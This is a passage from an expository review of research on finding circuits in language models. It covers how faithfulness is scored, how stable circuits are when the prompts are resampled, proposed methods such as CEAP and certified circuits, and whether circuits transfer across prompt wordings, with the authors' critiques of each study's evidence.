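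### When a circuit scores badly on a single prompt

An averaged circuit could also fit some prompts well and others badly. Miller and colleagues raised this concern in 2024, after finding that the IOI circuit's scores varied enormously between individual sentences. They argued that a good circuit's scores should vary little over a task. Otherwise, the average may be good partly because scores far above 100% offset scores below zero.

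Wu and colleagues tested whether averaging is to blame for the most extreme scores. They used a variant of EAP-IG that weights the gradient at each step by how far the edge's value moves in that step, and found a separate circuit for each sentence, so that no other sentence could influence it. They worked with unfaithfulness, which they define as

U = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)|

where Q is the change in the preference for the right answer between the corrupted and the clean prompt. A value of 0 is perfect. On sentences like "The keys from the cabinets" in GPT-2 Small, with circuits of about 826 edges, most sentences had low values, but one reached about 20. Averaging over prompts can't be the explanation, since there was no averaging.

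The denominator was the main cause. Suppose Q is 0.01 in the full model and 0.06 in the circuit for one sentence, and 0.60 and 0.45 for another. The circuit is off by 0.05 on the first and 0.15 on the second, but U is 5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. In the experiments, too, the sentences with the worst U generally had a Q close to zero, and the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller for them than for other sentences.

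A small error can look huge because of the denominator. Wu and colleagues also asked why a circuit of fixed size misses a larger share of the effect when the effect is weak. They attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. When the model's preference is stronger on one prompt than on another, most of the difference comes from a few important edges, while the many minor edges contribute about the same amount on both. For example, suppose that on a prompt with a strong effect, the absolute scores of the edges in the circuit add up to 10 and those of all other edges to 2. The circuit then omits 2/12, or 17%, of the total. On a prompt with a weak effect, the sums might be 1 and 1.5, so a circuit of the same size would omit 60%.

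The evidence for this is a series of correlations in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, another small language model, on subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than. Weaker effects correlated with scores being spread over more edges. Wider spread correlated with a smaller share of the scores falling inside the circuit, and a smaller share correlated with worse U. The trends were fairly consistent, though many individual correlations were not statistically significant and greater-than had some exceptions.

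Wu and colleagues recommend adding up Q over all prompts before dividing. For the two sentences above, this gives a faithfulness of (0.06 + 0.45) / (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.84, whereas averaging the separate ratios, 6 and 0.75, gives 3.4. They also warn against trusting a good score on a single prompt. For the sentence that reached 20, U was only 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges but about 80 with some larger circuits. Because a small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence, they also report the worst value among all tested circuits of at least a given size.

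Their explanation accounts well for scores in the thousands of per cent, but it doesn't show that every bad score is harmless. Adding up before dividing lets errors cancel when a circuit overshoots on one prompt and falls short on another, even if neither denominator is small. Averaging the absolute gaps would keep these errors visible. The experiments also cover only circuits for single prompts or one template, while Miller and colleagues tested one circuit on sentences from 15 templates.

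Wu and colleagues report a failure that appears in the probabilities themselves rather than in a ratio. They ran the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on "The teachers the parent", a fragment with a different structure. The full model gave verbs of the correct grammatical number 0.12 more probability than verbs of the wrong number, and the fragment's own circuit preserved a lead of 0.07. With the circuit from the other sentence, the difference was −0.22, so the wrong verb forms became more probable.

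## How much circuits change when the prompts are redrawn

Researchers who find a circuit using a few hundred prompts for a task may find a different one using a second set of prompts written in the same way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat this as a sampling problem. They argue that a circuit is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and that researchers should report how much it would change if they drew a new sample of prompts.

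### From one prompt to a population

For an edge e, a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, Méloux and colleagues define the edge's causal effect as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, e from x′) − Y(x)

Y(x) is the output measure on x, and Y(x, e from x′) is the same measure after patching in edge e's value from x′. The effect has no sampling error, since repeating the experiment on the same pair of prompts gives the same number.

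A task circuit has to describe more than one pair. Discovery methods therefore aim at the population mean μ(e), the average of S over all the pairs that the task could produce. For IOI, these might be all the names, places and objects that fit the templates. Nobody can run them all, so researchers average over a sample of n pairs:

μ̂(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ S(e, xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

An edge's average effect over n prompts has a typical error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts. Suppose an edge has a mean effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 prompts, the typical error is 0.005, which is small enough to tell this edge from one with a mean of 0.05. But if a second edge has a mean of 0.098 and varies just as much, independently of the first, we need about 5,000 prompts for the difference between them to be twice its typical error.

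Small differences between edges' scores matter because discovery methods keep only the top-ranked edges. In the invented example below, the circuit is limited to two edges. The last column gives the averages for a new sample in which prompt 1 was drawn once, prompt 2 twice and prompt 4 once.

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Average in the new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
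| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.075 |

The first sample gives a circuit with edges A and B, and the second gives one with A and C. No average changed by more than 0.125, but the two circuits have a Jaccard index of 1/3. One swap can also cause others, because the usual selection method, as Wu and colleagues describe it, removes any edge that no longer connects to the rest of the circuit. If B was the only edge leading out of an earlier component, the method also removes the edges leading into that component.

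### How much the effects themselves vary

Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects by patching every edge of GPT-2 Small separately on each IOI prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP's standard deviations were lower than those from exact patching, but its means were lower by a larger proportion. Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP adds noise to effects that already depend heavily on the prompt.

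An average is still useful with variation of this size. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts determine the mean to within about 5%. But GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges to rank, and even an error that small can change which edges near the cutoff are included.

### Redrawing the data

To see what happens to whole circuits, they ran EAP-IG on IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than, in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They redrew the data in three ways. First, they made 100 bootstrap resamples by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and found a circuit for each resample. Second, they generated new datasets for the same task. Third, they paraphrased the prompts, except those for subject-verb agreement, which were too simple to paraphrase.

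For each case, the table gives the circuit error and the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.21 / 0.42 | 0.24 / 0.74 | 0.22 / 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.18 / 0.51 | 0.17 / 0.85 |
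| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.88 | 0.01 / 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.66 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.86 | 0.16 / 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.69 / 0.34 | 0.22 / 0.76 | 0.18 / 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 0.08 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.440 / 0.561 | 0.300 / 0.790 | 0.150 / 0.799 |

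The averages in the last row cover different tasks, because the paraphrase average omits subject-verb agreement. Without that task, the averages are 0.38 and 0.43 for bootstrapping, 0.16 and 0.75 for new datasets, and 0.15 and 0.80 for paraphrases. On the same tasks, paraphrasing changed the circuits about as much as generating new data did, and bootstrapping changed them far more.

The gap between the first two columns is surprising, because the average over a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as the average over a fresh sample of the same size. Sampling noise alone would therefore make the columns similar. Méloux and colleagues take the gap as a sign that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism persists when the wording changes. But new datasets contain sampling noise too, so some other difference between the datasets, perhaps in their size or make-up,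 seems a likelier cause, especially as the circuit error for Llama on IOI falls from 0.66 to 0.15 between the two columns.

The circuits were also very small. With EAP-IG and ordinary patching, they had between 1 and 26 edges, compared with about 826 in the circuits that Wu and colleagues tested on single sentences. Llama's IOI circuit had seven edges, so replacing just three of them lowers the Jaccard index to 0.4. GPT-2 Small's agreement circuit had a single edge, so its perfect overlap means only that the method picked the same edge every time. High overlap also doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the full model's answers. The two Llama models' agreement circuits were fairly stable, but they gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts.

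Méloux and colleagues report that circuits are less stable in larger models and that instruction training makes little difference. The evidence on size is thin. GPT-2 Small's results are informative only on IOI, where its bootstrap overlap was 0.67, compared with 0.39 and 0.34 for the Llama models. With new datasets or paraphrases, GPT-2 Small and the base Llama model had nearly the same overlap. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so even the bootstrap gap may not be due to size.

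Wu and colleagues describe the paraphrasing results in stronger terms, writing that paraphrased prompts "can yield dramatically different circuits". They cite the 2025 version of the paper, which covered only EAP-IG. The 2026 results don't support that wording. Paraphrased prompts gave the highest average overlap of the three conditions, and their lowest value, 0.64 for Llama on greater-than, means that two circuits of equal size share 78% of their edges. Wu and colleagues' own evidence that templates matter comes from a separate experiment with circuits for single prompts.

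### Keeping the prompts and changing the method

The choice of method can matter more than the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues compared two EAP-IG circuits for the greater-than task in Llama Instruct. They built one by summing the scores and replacing ablated edges with their mean values, and the other by taking the median score and using values from the corrupted prompt. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.086, which means they shared three edges. Their circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20, so there is almost no reason to prefer one over the other based on error.

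They then varied the resampling, scoring, averaging, ablation and pruning together in GPT-2 Small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. Four appeared in more than 80%, including the edge from head 9.9, one of the IOI name movers, to the output. The researchers acknowledge that an overlap index weighted by importance might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery.

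Changing the corrupted prompt changes the quantity being estimated. Another experiment corrupted the inputs by adding random noise to the token vectors. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. More data would not remove this kind of disagreement, because different parts of a model may respond to slight and severe disturbances.

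They mainly recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also publish its average overlap and the variation in its error under bootstrap resampling. They also ask for tests with other settings and other kinds of corruption.

### A more accurate score

One way to steady a circuit is to estimate the effects better. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps and computes a gradient at each. Let a_k be the edge's value after k steps, M the output measure and g_k the gradient of M with respect to the edge's value at that point. For an edge that carries a single number, the two scores are

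EAP-IG: ((a_K − a_0) / K) × Σₖ g_k

CEAP: Σₖ g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

with k running from 0 to K − 1. For an edge that carries a vector, one adds up the scores of its entries. EAP-IG gives each gradient the same weight, as though the edge's value moved equally far in every step. CEAP weights each gradient by the distance the value actually moves, a quantity known as conductance.

The difference can reverse a ranking. In an example from their proof, two edges contribute separately to the output, and the input moves in three steps.

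| | Movement in each step | Gradient in each step | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Edge 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Edge 1 changes most where the output doesn't respond to it. EAP-IG spreads that change evenly over the three steps, so it overstates edge 1's effect and ranks it first. CEAP correctly ranks edge 2 first.

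Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives a larger absolute score to the branch whose patching changes the output more. EAP-IG lacks this guarantee. The theorem covers exact conductance, but in GPT-2 and Pythia they approximated it with a sum over 200 steps, which approaches the exact value as the steps get smaller. In a real transformer, later components combine what earlier ones write, so the output isn't a plain sum of branches. They argue that the case is still relevant because the residual stream is a sum and any function is approximately a sum for small enough changes.

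The stability test compared pairs of circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 per task. It covered the same three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, one template at a time. Across circuit sizes, CEAP's overlap was higher than EAP-IG's or about equal to it. The results are plotted as curves, with no single number given for the gain.

However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL, they needed fewer edges to reach low unfaithfulness on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results on IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest that the improvement was inconsistent because both methods score edges along the path the model follows when everything changes together, while ablating the rest of the model forces it onto another path. CEAP makes the ranking more repeatable, but there is weaker evidence that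 it makes the circuit better.

### Keeping only what survives deletion

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scoring method unchanged and chooses components by vote. It deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, finds a circuit from what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. The method includes a component that appears in more than, say, 95% of the circuits and excludes one that is missing from more than 95%. Otherwise it abstains, and the final circuit omits the component. Because the scores for each example can be stored and reused, 1,000 rounds on an image network took only 2.4 times as long as one.

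The vote comes with a guarantee about edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With a threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number of edits that the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Suppose p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. If one image is replaced, the new image is absent from 60% of the rounds, and those rounds come out as before. At most 40% of the votes can change, so a component with 95% support keeps at least 55%, still a majority. With two edits, up to 64% of the votes could change and the majority could be lost. The formula therefore gives r = 1. Anani and colleagues prove only that the majority stays the same, although they state the theorem as though the certified circuit itself did. A component whose support fell to 55% would no longer pass the 95% threshold.

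Most of their experiments used image-recognition networks. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the certified circuits in ResNet-101 kept 34% of the network's channels and classified 95% of the images correctly. The ordinary circuits reached their best score, 83%, with 70% of the channels. When the researchers searched again on other image collections, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did, except on a collection of objects from outside the ImageNet classes. They also report that the circuits converge when the random deletions use different seeds.

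The intact network's accuracy was only 78%, so the circuits did not reproduce its behaviour. The researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on crocodiles.

They also tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using EAP-IG and 100 prompts per task. On new prompts of the same kind, certified and ordinary circuits both reached 100% accuracy, but the certified circuits used fewer edges: 13% compared with 30% on IOI, and 1% compared with 4% on greater-than. When the IOI prompts contained added distractions, the certified circuit needed 49% of all edges to reach its best score, while the ordinary one needed 80%. They report no overlap results for language like those across image collections, so the language evidence concerns size and accuracy more than structure.

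On greater-than, the method deleted each prompt with a probability of 99%, which left an average of one prompt out of 100. At that rate, the vote is nearly a count of how often each edge appears in circuits for single prompts. An edge that matters a great deal on half the prompts and not at all on the rest would fail to reach a 90% threshold, and the method would abstain. The resulting circuit is stable partly because it leaves out edges that the model uses on only some inputs.

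### Noise or a different computation

A low Jaccard index between two circuits has at least two possible causes. Suppose the model relies on edge B for half the prompts and on edge C for the other half. A random sample of 100 prompts could easily contain 56 of the first kind and 44 of the second, and a tight cutoff would then keep B and drop C. Another sample could reverse the result. Now suppose the model relies equally on both edges for every prompt, but the gradient estimates are noisy. The circuits would switch between B and C in much the same way.

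Méloux and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 Small's overlap scores sometimes fell into separate clusters. They interpret this as the method switching between distinct circuits that fit the data equally well. Either cause could produce such clusters, and so could a single edge near the cutoff whose removal also removes several others.

A larger sample wouldn't show whether the model uses different edges on different prompts or the estimates were noisy, since it steadies the averages in both cases. One would have to patch B and C on each prompt separately. The exact effects will fall into two groups if the model uses different edges, but not if the estimates were noisy. Méloux and colleagues leave separating these two sources of variance to future work. Even two clear groups wouldn't show whether B and C carry the same information to the same place.

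## Whether a circuit found on one wording holds for another

New prompts drawn for a task often keep the same wording, so a circuit can work on them and still fail when the sentences take another form. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit on prompts that should defeat its supposed algorithm. The circuit held up surprisingly well, and the model reused all the circuit's components while adding only some input edges. This was only one hand-built circuit in one small model, but Rai and colleagues have since tested automatically found circuits on four tasks.

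### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion. Each variant keeps the task's rule but changes its complexity (three people instead of two), its syntax ("John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John") or its vocabulary ("Person X" instead of a name). For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit made up of the top 5% of edges. They then compared pairs of variants that differ in only one of these ways. After excluding tasks that a model performed badly and one pair whose scores were too unstable, they had 136 pairs across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

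Let C_i be the circuit for variant i, D_j the test prompts for variant j, and f the faithfulness. Transfer from i to j fails if

f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j) > max(ε_i, ε_j)

The left side is how far the borrowed circuit scores below the variant's own circuit on the same prompts. Each ε is a noise floor. To estimate it, the researchers drew two bootstrap samples from a variant's 200 test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and set ε to the 95th percentile of the differences. The median ε was 0.056. At that value, if the variant's own circuit scores 0.90, a borrowed circuit that scores 0.80 fails and one that scores 0.86 passes.

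The floor reflects only random variation in which test prompts were chosen. Because the circuits were held fixed, it doesn't include the variation from repeating the circuit search on new prompts. A shortfall slightly above the floor is therefore weak evidence that two variants use different mechanisms.

| Task | Variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
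| Entity binding | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. But the totals mostly reflect entity binding, because in 98 of the 136 pairs the variants differ only in how many boxes the prompt lists or which box the question is about. Results varied across the other tasks. Circuits for sequence completion always transferred. On addition, no transferred circuit fell short by more than 0.03, so the two failures there were tiny. On IOI, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways.

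Qwen showed the most striking drop on prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and then ask what one box contains. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own questions, but the full results give 0.80.) Rai and colleagues write that transfer weakens with distance, but the scores look more like a sudden drop at the end of the list. The first-box circuit scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about each of the first seven boxes. The circuits for boxes two to six also did badly on the eighth, scoring 0.29 to 0.63. Something about the last item seems to matter more than the distance between boxes.

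### The seven pairs that failed both ways

Rai and colleagues regard failure in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms, but in three of the seven pairs one of the two failures was slight. For example, on questions about the third box, Qwen's eighth-box circuit scored 0.96 and its third-box circuit scored 1.08. This counts as a failure for the eighth-box circuit, even though it came closer to the full model's behaviour than the third-box circuit did.

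The other four pairs are more convincing. In Llama, the first-box circuit scored 0.52 on questions about the eighth box, compared with 0.91 for the eighth-box circuit. On questions about the first box, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the first-box circuit. The remaining three pairs, one in each model, compare IOI prompts that use names with IOI prompts that use "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2 Small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The failure to transfer also appeared when the researchers ablated each edge directly instead of estimating its effect with gradients.

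This change may alter more than the vocabulary. The letter prompts end with "gave a drink to Person", and "Person" also appears earlier, before each letter. An induction head could therefore find both candidates by looking for what followed "Person" earlier, which it can't do in the version with names.

Even here, the borrowed circuits recovered between 52% and 79% of the behaviour. Circuits for unrelated tasks often do far worse on each other's prompts, sometimes worse than an empty circuit. The two circuits in each of the four pairs therefore seem to share a large part, with important additions for each variant.

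### What one-way transfer can mean

In Llama, the circuit for three-person IOI scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the two-person circuit's 0.90. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on three-person prompts. The harder prompts may need everything the easier ones need and something more. Rai and colleagues suggest this explanation for one-way transfer in general, but also suggest that the variants may use distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

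A third possibility is that one of the two circuits is poor. Qwen's circuit for lists of three boxes recovered only 0.41 of the behaviour on its own prompts. The circuits for the six other list lengths all beat that score, so all six transferred to the three-box prompts, while the three-box circuit fell well short on the other six lengths. This one poor circuit therefore produced six of the 86 one-way pairs, and those six give little evidence about how the model handles lists of different lengths.

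The test also does not detect overshooting. Qwen's circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on two-box prompts, nearly twice the full model's effect, while the two-box circuit scored 1.11. The test counts this as successful transfer because there is no shortfall, though a test based on distance from 1 would count it as a failure.

### Edge overlap says little about transfer

Pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction typically shared fewer edges (median Jaccard index 0.45) than pairs that transferred one way (0.55) or both ways (0.54). When Rai and colleagues found circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's prompts, the index was 0.58. Two random sets of 5% of the edges have an index of 0.026. Nearly all the overlaps are far above chance, and typical ones are close to what repeating the search on the same wording would give.

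Overlap between two circuits can be a poor guide to whether each works on the other's prompts. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap index of only 0.36, yet each was exactly as faithful on the other's prompts as the circuit found on those prompts. In the same model, the IOI circuits for names and for letters had an index of 0.38, but neither worked on the other's prompts.

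### Two groups of sentence patterns

Wu and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion about wording, mainly from the overlap between circuits. They took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts from many templates, including "The keys from the cabinets" and "The teachers the parent". For each prompt, they used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small. They chose the circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2, then compared every pair of circuits.

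The circuits fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group. Noise in the search can't easily explain this, since it would also have made circuits within a group differ. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and for the IOI and greater-than tasks.

The evidence is less clear on the other tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the circuits stayed above the 0.2 limit even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges, so the circuits being compared don't reproduce the behaviour well. The greater-than templates appear to differ only in the decade of the starting year, and most of their circuits formed a smooth continuum instead of separate groups.

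The agreement templates may explain why there are two groups. In six of the fifteen sentence patterns, the clean and corrupted prompts differ in the last word, as in "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents". The model predicts the verb from that same position, so it may not need attention to fetch the noun's number. In the other nine patterns, the prompts differ earlier, as in "The keys from the cabinets" and "The key from the cabinets", so some attention head has to carry the number forward. If this separates the groups, the model could follow the same rule of matching the verb to its noun in both and still need different edges to do it.

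### Is a complete task circuit out of reach?

Wu and colleagues argue that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task, because different templates activate different circuits and a task can be expressed in an unlimited number of templates. They also argue that researchers can't rely on a circuit to control the model's behaviour, because an input may use a template that nobody tested.

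The conclusion about completeness depends on whether new kinds of circuit keep appearing as one adds templates, not just on the number of templates. A thousand templates might use a thousand circuits or only two, and the agreement result, in which many templates fell into two groups, is evidence for the smaller number. One could group the circuits from ten templates, then twenty, then forty, and check whether the number of groups levels off.

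The argument also holds only if circuits with low overlap fail on each other's prompts, and the addition circuits in Llama are a counterexample. Wu and colleagues report one direct test, in which a circuit from one agreement sentence made GPT-2 Small prefer the wrong verb forms on another. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap index of 0.126, so they shared about 164 edges. That is roughly ten times as many as expected by chance, yet the transfer still failed badly. But this test covers only one pair of sentences. Rai and colleagues provide better evidence on transfer because they tested 136 pairs, and in one of their tasks every circuit transferred.

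If a task uses only a few kinds of circuit, researchers could merge them into one that is faithful on all known templates, as happens when they mix the prompts of two tasks. The merged circuit would be complete in the sense that it reproduces the behaviour, but it wouldn't describe a single mechanism.

The warning about control is better supported. Good results on tested templates don't guarantee good results on a new one, even if there are few circuits. Wu and colleagues suggest using the similarity between template circuits as a rough measure of how far to trust an intervention. They also propose defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make "one task, one circuit" true by definition, but it would help in practice only if one could predict which circuit a new prompt will use. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet.

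### Sparse training

A person can solve all the agreement sentences with one rule, so Wu and colleagues see separate circuits as a sign that the model has learned redundant algorithms. They asked whether a different kind of training would make the model merge these algorithms. Gao and colleagues had trained small transformers on code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. Each part of such a model can connect to only a few others, and the circuits for its tasks are smaller. In some of the models, Gao and colleagues also set all but the largest activations to zero.

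Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a sparse one of similar accuracy, in which 3.7 million of 110 million weights were nonzero. They used two Python programming tasks. In the first, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the second, it has to continue correctly after "else" or "elif", which introduce alternatives in a program. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits for prompts from different templates. Each circuit contains about 5.2% of the edges.

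| Task | Ordinary model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 0.369 | 0.312 |
| "else" or "elif" | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Sparse training didn't make the circuits for different templates more similar. Among the sparse models, though, removing more weights raised the overlap between templates. On quotation marks, the overlap index rose from 0.306 with 14.8 million nonzero weights to 0.342 with 0.9 million. But the overlap between circuits for the two tasks rose as well. A model with few connections may have to reuse them for everything, which would raise both numbers without merging any algorithms. Keeping only the largest activations lowered the overlap between templates.

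These results do not support the idea that sparsity solves the problem, but they are also only weak evidence of the problem itself. An index between 0.31 and 0.39 means two circuits of equal size share about half their edges, far more than the nearly separate groups in GPT-2 Small. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would show whether the unshared half matters.

### Circuits that record positions

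If the agreement templates differ in where the model has to fetch the number from, a circuit that records token positions should show it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* extends EAP to give each edge a separate score at each position. It also scores connections between positions inside an attention head. To do so, it replaces one vector with its value from the corrupted prompt: the destination's query, a source's key, or the value that the head would copy from a source. If z is the head's usual output and z* its output after the replacement, then

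score = (z* − z)ᵀ ∇M

where ∇M is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the head's output.

Scoring edges separately at each position prevents effects from cancelling across positions and keeps an edge with many small effects from outranking one with a single large effect. Suppose one edge has an effect of 0.2 at each of ten positions, and another has an effect of 1.5 at only one. Summing over positions gives the first edge a score of 2 and ranks it higher, although the second has the largest effect at any one position. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, ranking edges by their largest effect at any position instead of the sum replaced 17.5% of the top 1% of edges. Keeping the ranking method fixed and changing the subset of the data replaced only 3.6%.

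When prompts differ in length, the same position number can fall on different parts of each prompt, so the method uses a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both carry the label "subject". The method adds up the scores within each span before averaging over prompts. A person or a language model can write the schema. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. They were also much smaller on IOI and a test of gender bias.

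Schemas help with prompts of different lengths but not with every change of wording, because the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. A schema that labels the indirect object and the subject can't cover both "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary". Labeling the spans "first name" and "second name" would keep the order fixed, but the same label would cover different roles. The best schema may also depend on the model. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, schemas written by a language model gave slightly more faithful circuits than the one people designed for GPT-2 Small.

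Recording positions makes a circuit more exact for one sentence pattern but harder to apply to another.

### Different circuits without a change of wording

Other research suggests that models can use several mechanisms for a single task. According to Rai and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in 2025 that three mechanisms interact in entity binding, where earlier work had identified one circuit. Nikankin and colleagues found the same year that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm.

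The arithmetic finding and the nearly perfect transfer between addition circuits in Llama can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Each of those circuits came from 600 problems and contained 5% of the model's edges, so it could easily include many heuristics. The variants also differed mainly in phrasing and number of terms. If the choice of heuristic depends on the numbers, circuits for "20 + 40" and "the sum of 20 and 40" would contain the same mixture of heuristics and transfer well.

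Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, varying the numbers but keeping the wording fixed. Sun divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and scored every edge on each subtask. To compare two subtasks, Sun calculated the rank correlation between their scores across all edges, which is 1 if the edges rank in the same order on both. With four edges, swapping the last two in one ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8. Sun calls a model's circuit stable if the average correlation between subtasks is high.

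When Sun linked subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first is longer
- the second is longer
- the second has a single digit

The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. There was only one family at 0.4, and most splits appeared between 0.58 and 0.79. The correlation also covers more than 79,000 edges, so the order of the many unimportant ones can strongly affect it.

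Accuracy could change sharply between families, but within a family it declined smoothly as the numbers grew longer. Gemma tended to be more accurate when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points compared with the same lengths in reverse order. Sun concludes from this that the model hasn't fully learned that addition is commutative.

Sun proposes using stability to predict how well a model generalizes. The evidence so far is a correlation in a few models, and it doesn't include a test that measures stability first and then uses it to predict accuracy on new kinds of problem. In one experiment, asking two larger models to reason step by step about sports statements raised both their accuracy and their stability. But Sun had split those statements at random, so the result concerns how much the scores vary between samples and doesn't show whether a circuit carries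 over to a different kind of prompt.

An experiment with logical expressions shows why instability is hard to interpret. Adding parentheses to an expression with only "not" and a truth value doesn't change the answer. Yet phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, used significantly different circuits with and without parentheses, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. When the expressions also contained "and", the circuits differed too, but performance stayed about the same. Sun considers different circuits appropriate in this case, because parentheses can change the answer. A low correlation between circuits is therefore a warning only if one already knows that both kinds of prompt call for the same procedure.

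## When different circuits carry out the same computation

Copying an earlier word requires the same procedure whether the word is common or rare, so researchers can change the words in a copying prompt without changing the rule the model has to follow. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for common and rare words differed in structure but mostly worked on each other's prompts. They call such differences phantom specialization.

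### Copying common and rare words

Each prompt in the literal sequence copying task has five random words, a target word, ten other random words, and then the first five words again. The model has to output the target. In a shorter version, "lamp river cold stone desk apple lamp river cold" should continue with "stone". The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with new ones, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

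The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in that data, with 703 words of matched lengths in each. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. For every model and condition, they drew three samples of words and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits. Removing a circuit's edges lowered the model's accuracy to almost zero. The four larger models solved at least 92.9% of the prompts in every band, but the smallest solved only 30% to 67%, so its results are less informative.

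| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 74% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 51% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 36% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 39% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 27% |

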